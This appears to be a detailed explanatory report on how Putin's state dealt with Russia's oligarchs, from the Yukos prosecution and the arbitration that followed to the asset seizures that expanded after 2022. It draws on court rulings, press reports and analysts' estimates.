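Khodorkovsky's quarrel with Putin became public on 19 February 2003, when he gave a presentation on corruption at a meeting between Putin and leading businessmen, in front of television cameras. One of his examples was the state oil company Rosneft, which had just paid about $600 million for a small producer called Severnaya Neft. Putin responded by bringing up how Yukos had acquired its own assets, and said he was returning the ball to Khodorkovsky. Andrei Illarionov, Putin's economic adviser at the time, later gave evidence that it was clear to him after the meeting that Khodorkovsky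 was no longer tolerated and could be attacked, according to the High Court of Justice's summary in *Hulley Enterprises Ltd v. The Russian Federation* (2026).

Khodorkovsky's pipeline plans also threatened the state's control of oil exports. The state company Transneft owned the main export pipelines, so the government could decide how much oil each producer sent abroad. Yukos wanted private pipelines to China and to the Arctic port of Murmansk, from which tankers could supply the United States. In May 2003 it signed an agreement with China's state oil company, although the Russian government insisted that pipelines would remain state-owned.

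Meanwhile Khodorkovsky was discussing the sale of a large stake to ExxonMobil or ChevronTexaco. In early October the press reported that ExxonMobil was interested in buying up to 40 percent of the merged company for about $25 billion. Putin accepted some foreign investment in oil. In June he had attended the London ceremony at which BP signed a deal for half of the oil business of Fridman and his partners. But the ExxonMobil sale would have been much larger and would have given a powerful American company a direct interest in Khodorkovsky's safety.

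### From the first arrests to the end of Yukos

In June 2003 police detained a Yukos security manager, Alexei Pichugin, on suspicion of murder. On 2 July they arrested Platon Lebedev, Khodorkovsky's closest business partner, over the 1994 privatisation of a fertiliser company. In September Illarionov warned Khodorkovsky that he was in danger and should leave Russia. Khodorkovsky replied that he had committed no offence and did not want to go. On 25 October armed FSB officers boarded his plane at Novosibirsk airport and took him to Moscow, where prosecutors charged him with fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion. Five days later they froze about 44 percent of Yukos's shares. Khodorkovsky resigned as head of the company on 3 November.

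The tax authorities then pursued Yukos itself. Between December 2003 and 2006 they reassessed its taxes for 2000 to 2004 and demanded more than $24 billion in all. Yukos might have been able to pay the first bill, about $3.4 billion for 2000, but the authorities made payment almost impossible. According to *European Court of Human Rights finds for Yukos Oil Company* (2011), by the barristers' chambers Monckton Chambers, the authorities froze all the company's assets as soon as they made the first assessment, emptied its bank accounts, forbade it to use its assets to pay the tax, and fined it for not paying. Yukos offered its shares in Sibneft instead, but the bailiffs refused them. By then the two companies' merger was being undone and ownership of the shares was in dispute.

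The bailiffs chose to sell Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that produced about 60 percent of Yukos's oil. An investment bank working for the justice ministry had valued it at $14.7 billion to $17.3 billion after deducting its tax debts. Gazprom was the expected buyer. But a few days before the sale, Yukos filed for bankruptcy in Houston, and a judge there temporarily barred Gazprom and its Western banks from taking part. The banks withdrew their loans.

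A Gazprom subsidiary attended the auction on 19 December 2004 but did not bid. Baikal Finance Group won with a bid of $9.37 billion. The company had existed for about two weeks and was registered in the provincial city of Tver. Putin said its owners were private individuals with long experience in energy. Within days the owners sold Baikal to Rosneft, whose spending Khodorkovsky had criticised at the Kremlin.

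Yukos survived for almost three more years. In March 2006 Western banks that had lent it money asked a Moscow court to declare it bankrupt, and Rosneft took over their loan. The court declared Yukos bankrupt on 4 August. Rosneft and Gazprom acquired nearly everything that was left, and on 21 November 2007 the authorities struck Yukos off the register of companies.

Khodorkovsky and Lebedev were each sentenced to nine years in prison in May 2005, and an appeal court cut the sentences to eight. In February 2007, a few months before the two men could have applied for parole, prosecutors charged them with money laundering and with embezzling practically all the oil that Yukos had produced over six years. The new charges were hard to reconcile with the earlier cases, in which the state had demanded tax on Yukos's profits from selling the same oil.

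In December 2010, before the judge announced his verdict, Putin said on television that a thief should sit in prison. The judge convicted both men and sentenced them to 14 years, counted from 2003, though later rulings shortened the terms. Putin pardoned Khodorkovsky on 20 December 2013, seven weeks before the Winter Olympics opened in Sochi. Khodorkovsky had asked for the pardon, without admitting guilt, because his mother was ill. He flew to Germany the same day, after more than ten years in custody.

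### What the other tycoons did

On the day of Khodorkovsky's arrest, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, of which he was a leading member, held an emergency meeting with two smaller business associations. The three groups warned in a statement that the arrest had damaged trust in the authorities and that only a clear statement from Putin could repair it.

Putin answered two days later, at a cabinet meeting. He refused to bargain over the work of prosecutors and courts and told people to stop speculating about the case. On 14 November he addressed the union's congress, where the delegates applauded him and did not press him about Khodorkovsky.

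In late November, Sibneft's owners halted the merger with Yukos, although Yukos had already paid them $3 billion for a fifth of Sibneft.

Two senior officials took more of a stand than the businessmen did. Voloshin resigned as Putin's chief of staff within days of the arrest. Kasyanov, the prime minister, said publicly that the freezing of Yukos's shares worried him, and Putin dismissed him the following February.

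The tycoons had good reason to keep quiet. They were still as open to prosecution over privatisation as in 2000, and other oil producers had used tax schemes like those of Yukos. Putin also kept saying he would not reverse privatisation in general, so each owner could hope that Yukos was an exception and that he would stay safe if he did not draw attention to himself. Almost eighteen years later, The Washington Times (2021) reported that no oligarch had challenged Putin politically since.

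### Did Yukos owe the tax?

Yukos avoided a great deal of tax. Its production companies sold oil cheaply to trading firms it controlled. These firms were registered in regions such as Mordovia, which could exempt local companies from much of their profit tax. The traders resold the oil at the market price, so most of the profit appeared where the tax was lowest.

The tax ministry treated the traders as shams and taxed Yukos as though it had sold the oil itself. It also refused Yukos the usual exemption from value-added tax on exports, because the traders, not Yukos, had claimed it. That refusal accounted for more than half of the $24 billion.

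Two tribunals later examined these demands and disagreed about how much of the scheme was illegal. In *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the Russian courts' view that the traders were shams and that Yukos owed tax. Three arbitrators in The Hague, hearing a separate claim by Yukos's majority shareholders, found illegal evasion through traders only in the small closed towns of Lesnoy and Trekhgorny. They saw no evidence of fraud in Mordovia, which Yukos had used most. They also concluded that Yukos had avoided very large sums by making false declarations under a tax treaty with Cyprus, a point the Russian authorities had never raised in their tax demands.

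So Yukos did owe taxes, though probably much less than the authorities claimed. But a government that mainly wanted its taxes would have let the company keep selling oil and pay over time. It would also have wanted the highest price for the subsidiary Yuganskneftegaz, since the proceeds were meant to pay the debt. Instead the authorities imposed new tax penalties a few weeks before the auction, which made the subsidiary look less valuable, and cancelled them soon after Rosneft bought it. Sibneft and other oil companies had also used low-tax regions, and the state settled with them for far less.

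### Strasbourg and The Hague

Yukos's managers took the company's case to the European Court of Human Rights in 2004. In September 2011, the court found that Yukos had not had a fair trial in the first tax case, in which its lawyers had only four working days to study some 43,000 pages of documents. It also found that some of the penalties had no proper legal basis, and that the bailiffs had moved too fast and failed to weigh the alternatives to selling Yuganskneftegaz first. But it did not find that Russia had misused the proceedings to destroy the company, according to European Sources Online's *European court faults Russia over Yukos*. The court's judgment on compensation, *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2014), awarded the shareholders about €1.87 billion, but Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the government did not have to pay.

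The arbitrators in The Hague went much further on 18 July 2014. They held unanimously that Russia had breached the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to three companies that owned Yukos shares. IISD's *Yukos v. Russia* described this as the largest known award of its kind. The arbitrators put the shareholders' loss at almost $67 billion but awarded a quarter less because Yukos's tax fraud had contributed to its downfall.

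The arbitrators concluded that the state's main aim was "not to collect taxes but rather to bankrupt Yukos and appropriate its assets" (quoted in Mondaq's *Historic Award in the Yukos Majority Shareholders Arbitration*). They thought that officials had rigged the auction, that Baikal was a front for the state, and that Yuganskneftegaz had sold for far less than it was worth. Rechtspraak's *Russian Federation loses appeal concerning the Yukos arbitration* (2020), a summary by the Dutch courts, says they also believed that Russia wanted to eliminate Khodorkovsky as a potential rival to Putin.

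The two panels reached different conclusions about motive partly because they required different kinds of proof. The Strasbourg court at that time required direct evidence before it would accuse a government of bad faith. In Gusinsky's case it had a contract annex signed by a minister, and nobody produced anything comparable for Yukos. When the court had ruled on Khodorkovsky's own arrest in May 2011, it said that his case might raise suspicions about the authorities' real intentions, but that suspicion was not enough. The arbitrators were willing to infer a motive from what officials had done, and they heard witnesses such as Illarionov.

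The Strasbourg ruling therefore leaves open the possibility that the authorities acted for political reasons. The arbitrators' method suits the question better, since officials who want to ruin a company rarely write down why. Their strongest evidence, especially the cancelled penalties and Baikal's brief existence, is also hard to explain without a political motive.

### Politics, oil and officials

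Khodorkovsky's political activity best explains his arrest. The arrest came six weeks before a Duma election in which he and his partners were financing parties that competed with Putin's. Both liberal parties then fell below the 5 percent threshold for party-list seats, though they were already weak and might have failed anyway. Khodorkovsky's first sentence would have ended five months before the presidential election of March 2012, when Putin returned to the Kremlin, but the second case kept him in prison.

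The pending sale to ExxonMobil may explain the timing of the arrest, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Once an American company owned a large part of Yukos, Putin could not have moved against Yukos without a dispute with Washington.

Breaking up Yukos gave the state control over how much oil to produce and where to send it, which it could not get through taxes. Politics alone does not explain the break-up, since Khodorkovsky was already in jail. Nor does a wish for more revenue, because the government could get that by changing the law, as it did in 2004 when it closed the regional loopholes and raised taxes on oil exports for every producer. His arrest probably made those changes easier, since Yukos had led the lobbying against higher taxes.

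It also gave power to particular officials. Igor Sechin, Putin's deputy chief of staff, became chairman of Rosneft in July 2004, five months before it acquired Yuganskneftegaz. The acquisition made Rosneft far larger, though it remained under state control. Sechin was one of the siloviki (officials from the security services, police, prosecution and armed forces). Khodorkovsky has accused him of organising the case, but nobody has shown that Sechin personally took money from the sale.

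Illarionov's evidence suggests how these motives may have worked together. According to the High Court of Justice's summary of his testimony, Putin told him after the arrest that he had stopped shielding Khodorkovsky, who would now have to deal with "the boys" alone. The shareholders' side paid Illarionov $200,000, and he had left Putin's staff long before he testified. Even so, Russia accepted in the London proceedings that his account of this conversation was correct. On this account, Putin stopped holding back officials who wanted to go after Khodorkovsky. But he also took an active part afterwards by publicly defending the arrest and vouching for Baikal's owners.

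Illarionov's claim about a special unit to fabricate evidence against Yukos is weaker. He said he had heard about the unit from an official whom he would not name, and the High Court of Justice noted that Russia did not in the end use fabricated evidence against the company.

### Why foreign shareholders gave so little protection

Khodorkovsky had expected foreign investors and Western friends to deter an attack on Yukos. But much of its foreign ownership was only nominally foreign. The three companies that won the arbitration held about 61 percent of Yukos and were registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, but Khodorkovsky and his Russian partners had controlled them. Registration abroad allowed the companies to sue under a treaty, but it did not give them a foreign government that would defend them.

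The genuine foreign investors were thousands of scattered minority shareholders. The Americans among them could not bring their own treaty claims because Russia had never ratified its investment treaty with the United States. British and Spanish investors won their cases in 2010 and 2012, according to elEconomista's *International Tribunal Orders Russian Government to Pay Investors for Nationalization of Yukos*. Their awards were worth only a few million dollars, and Swedish courts later set both aside because the arbitrators lacked jurisdiction.

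Foreign companies that still wanted Russian oil had more to gain from working with the new owner, Rosneft. Chinese state companies and banks provided $6 billion against future oil deliveries, which helped Rosneft pay for Yuganskneftegaz. When Rosneft sold shares in London in 2006, BP bought about $1 billion worth. The Western banks that forced Yukos into bankruptcy got their money back by dealing with Rosneft. Russian shares fell sharply after Khodorkovsky's arrest, but oil prices were rising, and investors soon returned.

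The lawsuits also came too late to deter anyone. By the time the shareholders won their award, almost eleven years after the arrest and nearly seven after Yukos ceased to exist, Rosneft had been selling the oil for a decade.

### Collecting the award

Russia challenged the award in the Dutch courts for eleven years. In April 2016 a district court in The Hague agreed that Russia had never consented to arbitration, because it had signed the Energy Charter Treaty but not ratified it. An appeal court reversed this in February 2020. In November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected all of Russia's arguments except its claim that the shareholders had won by fraud, which another appeal court dismissed in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that dismissal on 17 October 2025, and AP (2025) reported that the judges called this "a definitive end" to the dispute. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion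 with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025).

The shareholders have also asked courts in other countries to let them seize Russian state property. In London, Russia argued that Khodorkovsky's group had acquired Yukos corruptly in 1995 and 1996. On 2 March 2026, Mr Justice Bright ruled that this would not matter even if true, because the three shareholder companies did not exist at the time and had later bought their shares legally. He allowed them to enforce the damages, but not yet their legal costs.

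Russia has appealed, but the Court of Appeal ordered it to deposit nearly £1 million first because of a "real risk" that it would not pay the shareholders' costs if it lost (Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). A federal court in Washington has considered pausing the American case until a higher court decides a similar one (Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*).

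Finding property to seize is much harder. Most of what Russia owns in the West has been frozen since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Ukraine's supporters want to use it for reparations. The law firm Jenner & Block's *The Yukos Saga Continues* mentions more than £25 billion of Russian state assets in Britain but calls it doubtful that commercial claimants will ever reach them.

The largest sum, about €200 billion of central bank assets, is at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Two of the shareholding companies applied in February 2026 to seize Russian assets there. A Brussels court refused in March, and their appeal is pending, according to the Russian state agency Prime's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). In Finland, a former Yukos subsidiary, Yukos Capital, is pursuing a separate claim for €4.3 billion. Kommersant's *Yle сообщила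 о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026) reports that there are probably too few Russian assets in Finland to cover this claim and the others filed there.

Khodorkovsky would not receive the money from the main award even if Russia paid, because he gave up his controlling interest in the holding company while in prison. That stake passed to his partner Leonid Nevzlin, who had fled to Israel.

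### Khodorkovsky in exile

After his release Khodorkovsky said he would not try to recover Yukos or compete for power. But in 2014 he relaunched Open Russia as an opposition movement. The following year Russian investigators charged him with ordering the 1998 murder of the mayor of Nefteyugansk, where Yuganskneftegaz was based. He denies the charge.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Khodorkovsky helped found the Russian Anti-War Committee, a group of exiled politicians, scholars and businessmen. In October 2025 the FSB opened a criminal case against him and other members, accusing them of plotting to seize power by force and forming a terrorist organisation. Kasyanov, who had lost his post as prime minister soon after questioning the Yukos case, was among the accused.

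On 8 June 2026 a Moscow court sentenced Khodorkovsky in his absence to ten years in prison for spreading false information about the army. According to The Moscow Times' *Khodorkovsky Jailed 10 Years in Absentia Over ‘War Fakes’* (2026), the case was based on a tweet about the number of Russian soldiers killed and a video about the bombing of a children's hospital in Kyiv. The court also banned him from running websites for five years.

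## What did the oligarchs who obeyed keep, and for how long?

Abramovich left the oil business on far better terms than Khodorkovsky. In September 2005 he and his partners agreed to sell almost 73 percent of Sibneft to Gazprom for $13.1 billion, close to the market price. That was more than 120 times what the state had received for 51 percent of the company under loans for shares. Nobody has established whether Abramovich could have refused to sell, but Gazprom paid him in full. Nine months before the deal, Rosneft had acquired the main part of Khodorkovsky's Yukos through a shell company.

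Abramovich had also taken a public job that few rich men would have wanted. At the end of 2000 he was elected governor of Chukotka, a poor and thinly populated region across the Bering Strait from Alaska, and he spent heavily from his own fortune on housing, schools and hospitals there. Sibneft benefited too, because its trading companies registered in Chukotka to save tax. Abramovich said he did not want a second term, but by 2005 Putin was appointing governors himself, and he gave Abramovich another term within weeks of the Sibneft sale. Abramovich stepped down in 2008.

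### Loans, scoldings and fines

Oleg Deripaska, who bought Abramovich's half of the aluminium company RusAl in 2003 and 2004, told the *Financial Times* in 2007 that he would give up his company if the state asked for it. "I don't separate myself from the state," he said. The following year metal prices collapsed, and Western banks could have taken RusAl's quarter stake in Norilsk Nickel, which was collateral for one of their loans. A state development bank lent RusAl $4.5 billion to pay them off.

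In June 2009 Putin, then prime minister, flew to Pikalyovo, a factory town east of St Petersburg. Three linked plants there, including one owned by Deripaska, had stopped work, and unpaid workers had blocked a main road. In front of television cameras, Putin accused the owners of greed and told them to pay the overdue wages that day. He called Deripaska over to sign a supply contract, then told him to give back the pen. Deripaska was humiliated but lost little else. He kept the plant, and the state bank later extended RusAl's loan.

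Potanin kept Norilsk Nickel, and he too paid when the Kremlin expected him to. His holding company built a ski resort for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. In May 2020 a Norilsk Nickel fuel tank in the Arctic spilled about 20,000 tonnes of diesel, and Putin rebuked Potanin on television for not replacing the tank in time. A court ordered the company to pay 146 billion roubles (about $2 billion), which it did without appealing.

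Vladimir Yevtushenkov fared worse, although he had never opposed Putin. His company, Sistema, owned the oil producer Bashneft. In September 2014 investigators put him under house arrest, and prosecutors asked a Moscow court to return Bashneft to the state, arguing that its privatisation had been illegal. The court agreed within weeks. Yevtushenkov went free that December, after losing Bashneft, and in 2016 the state sold its controlling stake in the company to Rosneft. After 2022 prosecutors used the same kind of lawsuit against hundreds of companies.

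### Putin's friends

While the older tycoons were paying for their safety, another group was getting rich from state companies and state contracts. In *Putin's Silovarchs* (2007), Treisman called its members silovarchs, a blend of siloviki and oligarchs. He wrote that most of Yeltsin's oligarchs had left politics and that veterans of the security services and law enforcement were taking over company boardrooms. These veterans could use intelligence networks, prosecutors and armed force against business rivals, while a banker of the 1990s could do so only by bribing or persuading officials.

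The term fits Sergei Chemezov well, since he served with Putin in the KGB in the 1980s and now runs Rostec, a state corporation that controls most of the arms industry. It fits Arkady Rotenberg and Yuri Kovalchuk less well, because they owe their positions to friendship with Putin, as OSW's *The Kremlin’s Loyal Praetorians* explains. Rotenberg practised martial arts with Putin in Leningrad in the 1960s and later made a fortune in construction, including work for Gazprom and on the bridge to occupied Crimea. Kovalchuk has worked with Putin since 1991 and is the main shareholder of Bank Rossiya.

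Kovalchuk's family also controls Russia's largest private media group. In 2011 the group bought about half of the stake in the former ORT that Abramovich had acquired from Berezovsky. Kovalchuk was already close to Putin and, unlike Berezovsky, did not need the channel to gain influence, so he had much less reason to turn it against the Kremlin.

Researchers disagree about how far the security services had taken over the state. Illarionov cites a 2006 study by the sociologist Olga Kryshtanovskaya, who found that people with a security background held 77 percent of 1,016 top government posts. Only about a third of them, or roughly a quarter of all the officials studied, disclosed that background openly. *The Russian Elite under Putin* (Rivera and Rivera, 2006) re-examined such claims and pointed to a neglected trend, the growing number of business people in government.

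### What obedient tycoons could still influence

Many of these businesspeople sat in regional parliaments or the upper house of the national parliament. According to The Straits Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026), the Kremlin used loyal businessmen to extend its influence in the regions and in return often let them lobby for their companies.

This lobbying sometimes worked. In August 2018 Putin's economic aide, Andrei Belousov, proposed taking about 500 billion roubles in extra profits from 14 metals, mining and chemical companies. The companies protested, their shares fell, and the government settled for promises to invest in projects it favoured. The metals companies did less well in 2021, when Belousov accused them of overcharging the state and the government imposed export duties on them for five months.

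Both disputes were about taxes on the tycoons' own industries. The tycoons had no comparable influence over foreign policy, although it cost them a great deal. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments began to sanction Putin's friends. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned Deripaska and RusAl, and it removed RusAl from the list the following year only after he had reduced his stake. There is no sign that his losses changed any of Putin's decisions.

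Tycoons also could not enter national politics without permission. Mikhail Prokhorov, Potanin's former partner, took over a small liberal party in 2011, lost control of it within months and publicly blamed Surkov, the official who had drawn up the guest list for the July 2000 meeting. The Kremlin let him run for president in 2012, and he won 8 percent of the vote. In 2016, after his news company RBC had reported on the business affairs of Putin's relatives, security officers searched the offices of his holding company. RBC's top editors left the next month, and Prokhorov sold RBC in 2017.

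OSW judges that Abramovich, Deripaska and Potanin now have minimal influence on the Kremlin's decisions, though they remain very rich. It also says that such men look after hidden assets for Putin, but it gives no evidence for this that a reader could check.

### The Kremlin meeting of 24 February 2022

On 24 February 2022, several hours after Russian troops began invading Ukraine, Putin met 37 business leaders in the Kremlin and told them he had had no other choice. No one has shown that he consulted any of them beforehand. OSW thinks he probably discussed the plan only with the heads of the Security Council, the defence ministry, the general staff and the FSB. The European Union nevertheless took an invitation to the meeting as evidence of closeness to Putin, and cited it among its reasons for sanctioning several of the guests.

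Many tycoons disliked the war, at least at first. Marandici (2025), in *Russia’s Oligarchs and the War on Ukraine*, found that 11 of the 15 richest Russians expressed regret about it in 2022. Fridman, who grew up in Ukraine, called the war a tragedy for both peoples, and Deripaska called it insanity. Potanin warned that confiscating the property of departing Western companies would take Russia back to 1917. These statements mostly avoided blaming Putin, and they stopped once the police began arresting anti-war protesters.

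Oleg Tinkov, the founder of an online bank, went further and denounced the war on Instagram as insane in April 2022. Within ten days he had sold his 35 percent stake in the bank's parent company to Potanin, another of Russia's richest men. Tinkov told *The New York Times* that officials had threatened to nationalise the bank unless it broke with him, and that he had received about 3 percent of what his stake was worth. The bank denied that anyone had made threats. Tinkov was already living abroad, and he later gave up his Russian citizenship.

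### Why sanctions did not turn the tycoons against Putin

The European Union froze about €21 billion of the tycoons' assets and Britain froze £22.7 billion, according to Marandici. Tycoons who lost their yachts, villas and bank accounts were unhappy, but they did not form an opposition. Some Western policymakers had hoped they would press Putin to end the war.

Sanctions could work in this way only if the tycoons had leverage over Putin, and they had very little. Their mines, steelworks and oil fields were in Russia, so they also had more to lose there than in the West. Quarrelling with Putin endangered those assets, and the West offered no dependable reward for it. Britain sanctioned Tinkov shortly before he denounced the war and did not lift the sanctions until July 2023.

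Fear also kept people quiet. OSW counts about 40 suspicious or unexplained deaths among Russian officials and senior managers from 2022 through 2025. It thinks some may have involved disputes over corrupt income. Nobody has shown how many were murders.

Most large fortunes recovered. Owners cut their stakes to below half, handed management to trusts or relatives, and sold more to China and India. Some profited when Western companies left. OSW's *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia* (2025) describes rules that required a departing foreign owner to sell at a discount of at least 60 percent and gave the state a further 35 percent, which could leave the seller with as little as 5 percent of the asset's value. Potanin bought the Russian business of the French bank Société Générale, and the gas tycoon Leonid Mikhelson bought Russian assets from Shell and Total.

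The 15 billionaires Marandici studied had a combined $271 billion in 2021 and $158 billion in 2022. The individual fortunes he lists for March 2025 add up to about $275 billion, though his chart shows $247 billion because it leaves out the last three men. He chose the 15 richest people of 2025, so his sample excludes anyone who had been ruined by then. Abramovich, who is not in the sample, was 36 percent poorer than in 2021.

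The sanctions also made it harder for the rich to live and keep their money abroad. At least twelve billionaires gave up Russian citizenship, and many moved to places such as Dubai or Israel, but others, including Fridman, returned to Russia. Those who stayed away risked losing their companies, because prosecutors began to treat foreign citizenship or residence as a reason to seize them.

### Prigozhin's army

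Only one businessman has been able to threaten Putin with force. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a former convict, opened restaurants in St Petersburg and then won large state contracts to feed schoolchildren and soldiers. He also founded Wagner, a mercenary force that fought in Syria, Africa and Ukraine and recruited tens of thousands of prisoners. By the spring of 2023 he was publicly accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, of withholding ammunition from Wagner.

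In June the defence ministry ordered all volunteer fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Putin supported the order, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of Wagner. On 24 June Wagner's men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft on the way. Khodorkovsky, in exile, urged Russians to support the mutiny, but no leading businessman in Russia publicly did so.

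That morning Putin called the mutiny treason. By evening he had agreed to drop the charges in a deal brokered by the president of Belarus, and the column turned back about 200 kilometres from Moscow. Five days later Putin received Prigozhin and his commanders in the Kremlin. No tycoon had ever got such a quick concession from him by owning a television channel or an oil company.

But Prigozhin's position had always depended on the state. Putin said afterwards that the government had paid Wagner's fighters more than 86 billion roubles in the previous year, and the army had supplied their heavy weapons. Prigozhin stopped being dangerous once his men had turned back. On 23 August, two months after the mutiny, his private jet crashed north of Moscow, killing him and the nine others on board. American officials believed an explosion had brought it down, and the Kremlin denied any involvement.

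Shoigu, whom Prigozhin had targeted, lost his job as defence minister in May 2024. He received another senior post, but the authorities arrested many of his subordinates, and a court sentenced one of his deputies to 13 years in prison for corruption. OSW considers Shoigu's group the only one of the main groups around Putin to have lost its assets and network.

### How prosecutors take a company

Since 2022 the state has been taking companies from owners who never opposed Putin. Prosecutors usually file a civil lawsuit asking a court to transfer shares or property to the state. They don't have to convict the owner of a crime first, although investigators often arrest him as well. The usual grounds are corruption, an illegal privatisation in the 1990s, foreign ties in a company the government considers strategic, or support for extremism.

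The courts nearly always side with prosecutors, and by 2025 an average case took one or two months. Konstantin Strukov, who owned the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto, lost the company eight days after prosecutors filed their claim. He belonged to the ruling party, and Putin had given him a state decoration in 2021.

Corruption suits became much more powerful after the Constitutional Court's ruling of 31 October 2024. The case concerned a man who had held public office in the Krasnodar region between 2001 and 2004. A district court had taken shares in 22 businesses, worth more than 9 billion roubles, from him and others. The defendants appealed, arguing that the prosecutors had sued too late because the Civil Code allows at most ten years. The regional court paused the case and asked the Constitutional Court whether this limit applied.

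The judges ruled that time limits did not apply to prosecutors' claims to recover property acquired through corruption. Lidings' *Application of Limitation Period to Anti-corruption Claims of Prosecutor's Office* explains that they saw time limits as a way to settle disputes between private parties with equal rights, whereas prosecutors in these cases act for the public. Parliament could set a limit for such cases, but it would have to be much longer than ten years.

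The ruling contained some protections for owners, according to Pepeliaev Group's *Russia’s Constitutional Court has resolved how limitation periods should be applied*. Prosecutors still had to prove that the official had done business for personal gain, and to trace the proceeds to the assets they wanted to seize. People who had dealt with him without knowing of the corruption were supposed to be safe. The judges also said the ruling did not cover claims about illegal privatisation.

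These protections have since weakened. In May 2025 the Constitutional Court also ruled on privatisation cases, and OSW reports that the time limit in them now runs from the day a prosecutor's inspection finds a violation. A prosecutor who finds a violation in a sale made thirty years ago can therefore still sue in time. Most of the tycoons' original deals are open to challenge again, despite Putin's promise in July 2000 to oppose reversing past privatisations. In September 2026 the prosecutor general, Alexander Gutsan, said that the state could take property acquired through crime from heirs and third parties, however long they had held it, according to Meduza's *Inherited property from a corrupt official in Russia* (2026).

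The corruption suits are often based on a law that bars officials and members of parliament from running a business. Strukov had sat in a regional parliament for more than twenty years, and Vadim Moshkovich, founder of the farming company Rusagro, had sat in the upper house from 2006 to 2014. The Kremlin had encouraged rich men to take such seats, and it was common knowledge that many of them kept running their companies. Prosecutors can now use the seats as grounds for taking the companies.

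### How much has the state taken?

The most detailed count comes from the Moscow law firm NSP, which tracks court decisions. The table gives NSP's figures in roubles, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей* (2026), except for the 2024 total on all grounds. That total is calculated from a statement in *Nationalization of Assets in russia Is Gaining Momentum* (2025), by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, that the state took 4.5 times as much in 2025 as in 2024. Ukraine is a party to the war, but its total for 2025 agrees with NSP's.

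| Period | Corruption suits | Taken in corruption suits | Taken on all grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 | 155 billion | about 700 billion |
| 2025 | 45 | almost 1.2 trillion | 3.1 trillion |
| January to August 2026 | 54 | about 745 billion | 980 billion |

An earlier version of NSP's count put the corruption cases of 2025 at 1.1 trillion roubles, about eight times the figure for 2024. The 980 billion for 2026 covers seizures on all grounds, so it is not comparable with that number. The comparable total was about 2 trillion roubles by the end of August 2025, which means seizures fell by half in a year. The corruption cases continued at nearly the same pace, at about 93 billion roubles a month compared with 100 billion in 2025. A partner at NSP thinks the total fell because the state had already taken many of the largest companies.

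Moshkovich's case accounts for much of the 2026 total. In May, a Moscow court ordered the seizure of his family's 49 percent stake in Rusagro while he was in custody on a separate fraud charge. He denies the corruption accusations. The Interior Ministry valued everything taken from him at 550 billion roubles ($7.6 billion). The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) described the seizure as apparently the largest of the recent wave. If NSP used a similar value, his assets made up about three quarters of what the state took in corruption suits in those eight months.

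A few large valuations can change these totals greatly. OSW cites an estimate of $12.5 billion for the company that controls Moscow's Domodedovo airport, which the state took in June 2025. At that value, the airport would be a quarter of the value of all the assets NSP had counted since the invasion began. But the state sold it early in 2026 for much less than OSW thinks it was worth.

Counts also differ in what they include. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) and the anti-corruption researcher Ilya Shumanov found that in 2024 the state took private companies worth a total of 1.1 trillion roubles, well above the total implied by the Ukrainian statement. NSP's first figure for the corruption cases of 2025 is the same by coincidence.

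Foreign companies lost more than 1.5 trillion of the 3.9 trillion roubles (about $50 billion) in NSP's total for February 2022 to June 2025. Of the rest, The Moscow Times (2025) attributes 1.07 trillion to corruption cases, 622 billion to "ineffective management" and 385 billion to faults in privatisation. By the autumn of 2026 the total had passed 7 trillion.

### Who received the companies?

Most seized companies go first to the federal property agency or to state corporations run by Putin's associates, such as Rostec and Rosneft. Within days of the ruling against Moshkovich, an affiliate of Rosselkhozbank, the state agricultural bank, was managing his farming assets. Dmitry Patrushev, the deputy prime minister who oversees the bank, is the son of Nikolai Patrushev, who succeeded Putin as head of the FSB in 1999. Rotenberg's group acquired chemical companies, and companies he controlled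 bought Domodedovo.

The law requires the state to auction confiscated property to the highest bidder, but Arnold Khachaturov, a researcher whom *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed, estimates that more than 90 percent ends up with state corporations or Putin's old friends. His estimate appears in NV's *No one is safe* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Journal*'s report.

The same report says that Moscow seizes companies to pay for the war, but the budget has gained little directly. Sales of state property raised 112 billion roubles in 2025, less than 4 percent of the value of what the state took that year. In 2024 they raised 130 billion, compared with total government revenue of 36.6 trillion. The state also receives dividends from the companies it keeps, but the seizures have mainly moved property from people with weak connections to people with strong ones. OSW adds that the new owners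 have poor legal title and hold their companies only because Putin allows it, which gives them a reason to stay loyal.

### Who has been spared?

*Forbes* counted a record 155 Russian billionaires in 2026, with $695.5 billion between them, according to The Moscow Times' *Record 155 Russians Make Forbes Billionaires List* (2026). In 2022, after the invasion and the fall in the stock market, there were 88 with $352.8 billion, as bne IntelliNews' *Russia’s oligarch wealth overtakes the entire population’s bank savings* reports. The steel owner Alexei Mordashov was the richest in 2026, with $39 billion. Potanin, one of the seven bankers of 1996, was second with $29.7 billion, and Alekperov, the founder of LUKoil, was third.

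The best-connected have mostly kept their companies. Abramovich was a governor, the fertiliser billionaire Andrey Guryev sat in the upper house, and Suleiman Kerimov, whose family once controlled Russia's largest gold miner, still sits there. Prosecutors could examine all three men's business affairs under the law they used against Moshkovich, but as of June 2026 they had not accused any of them.

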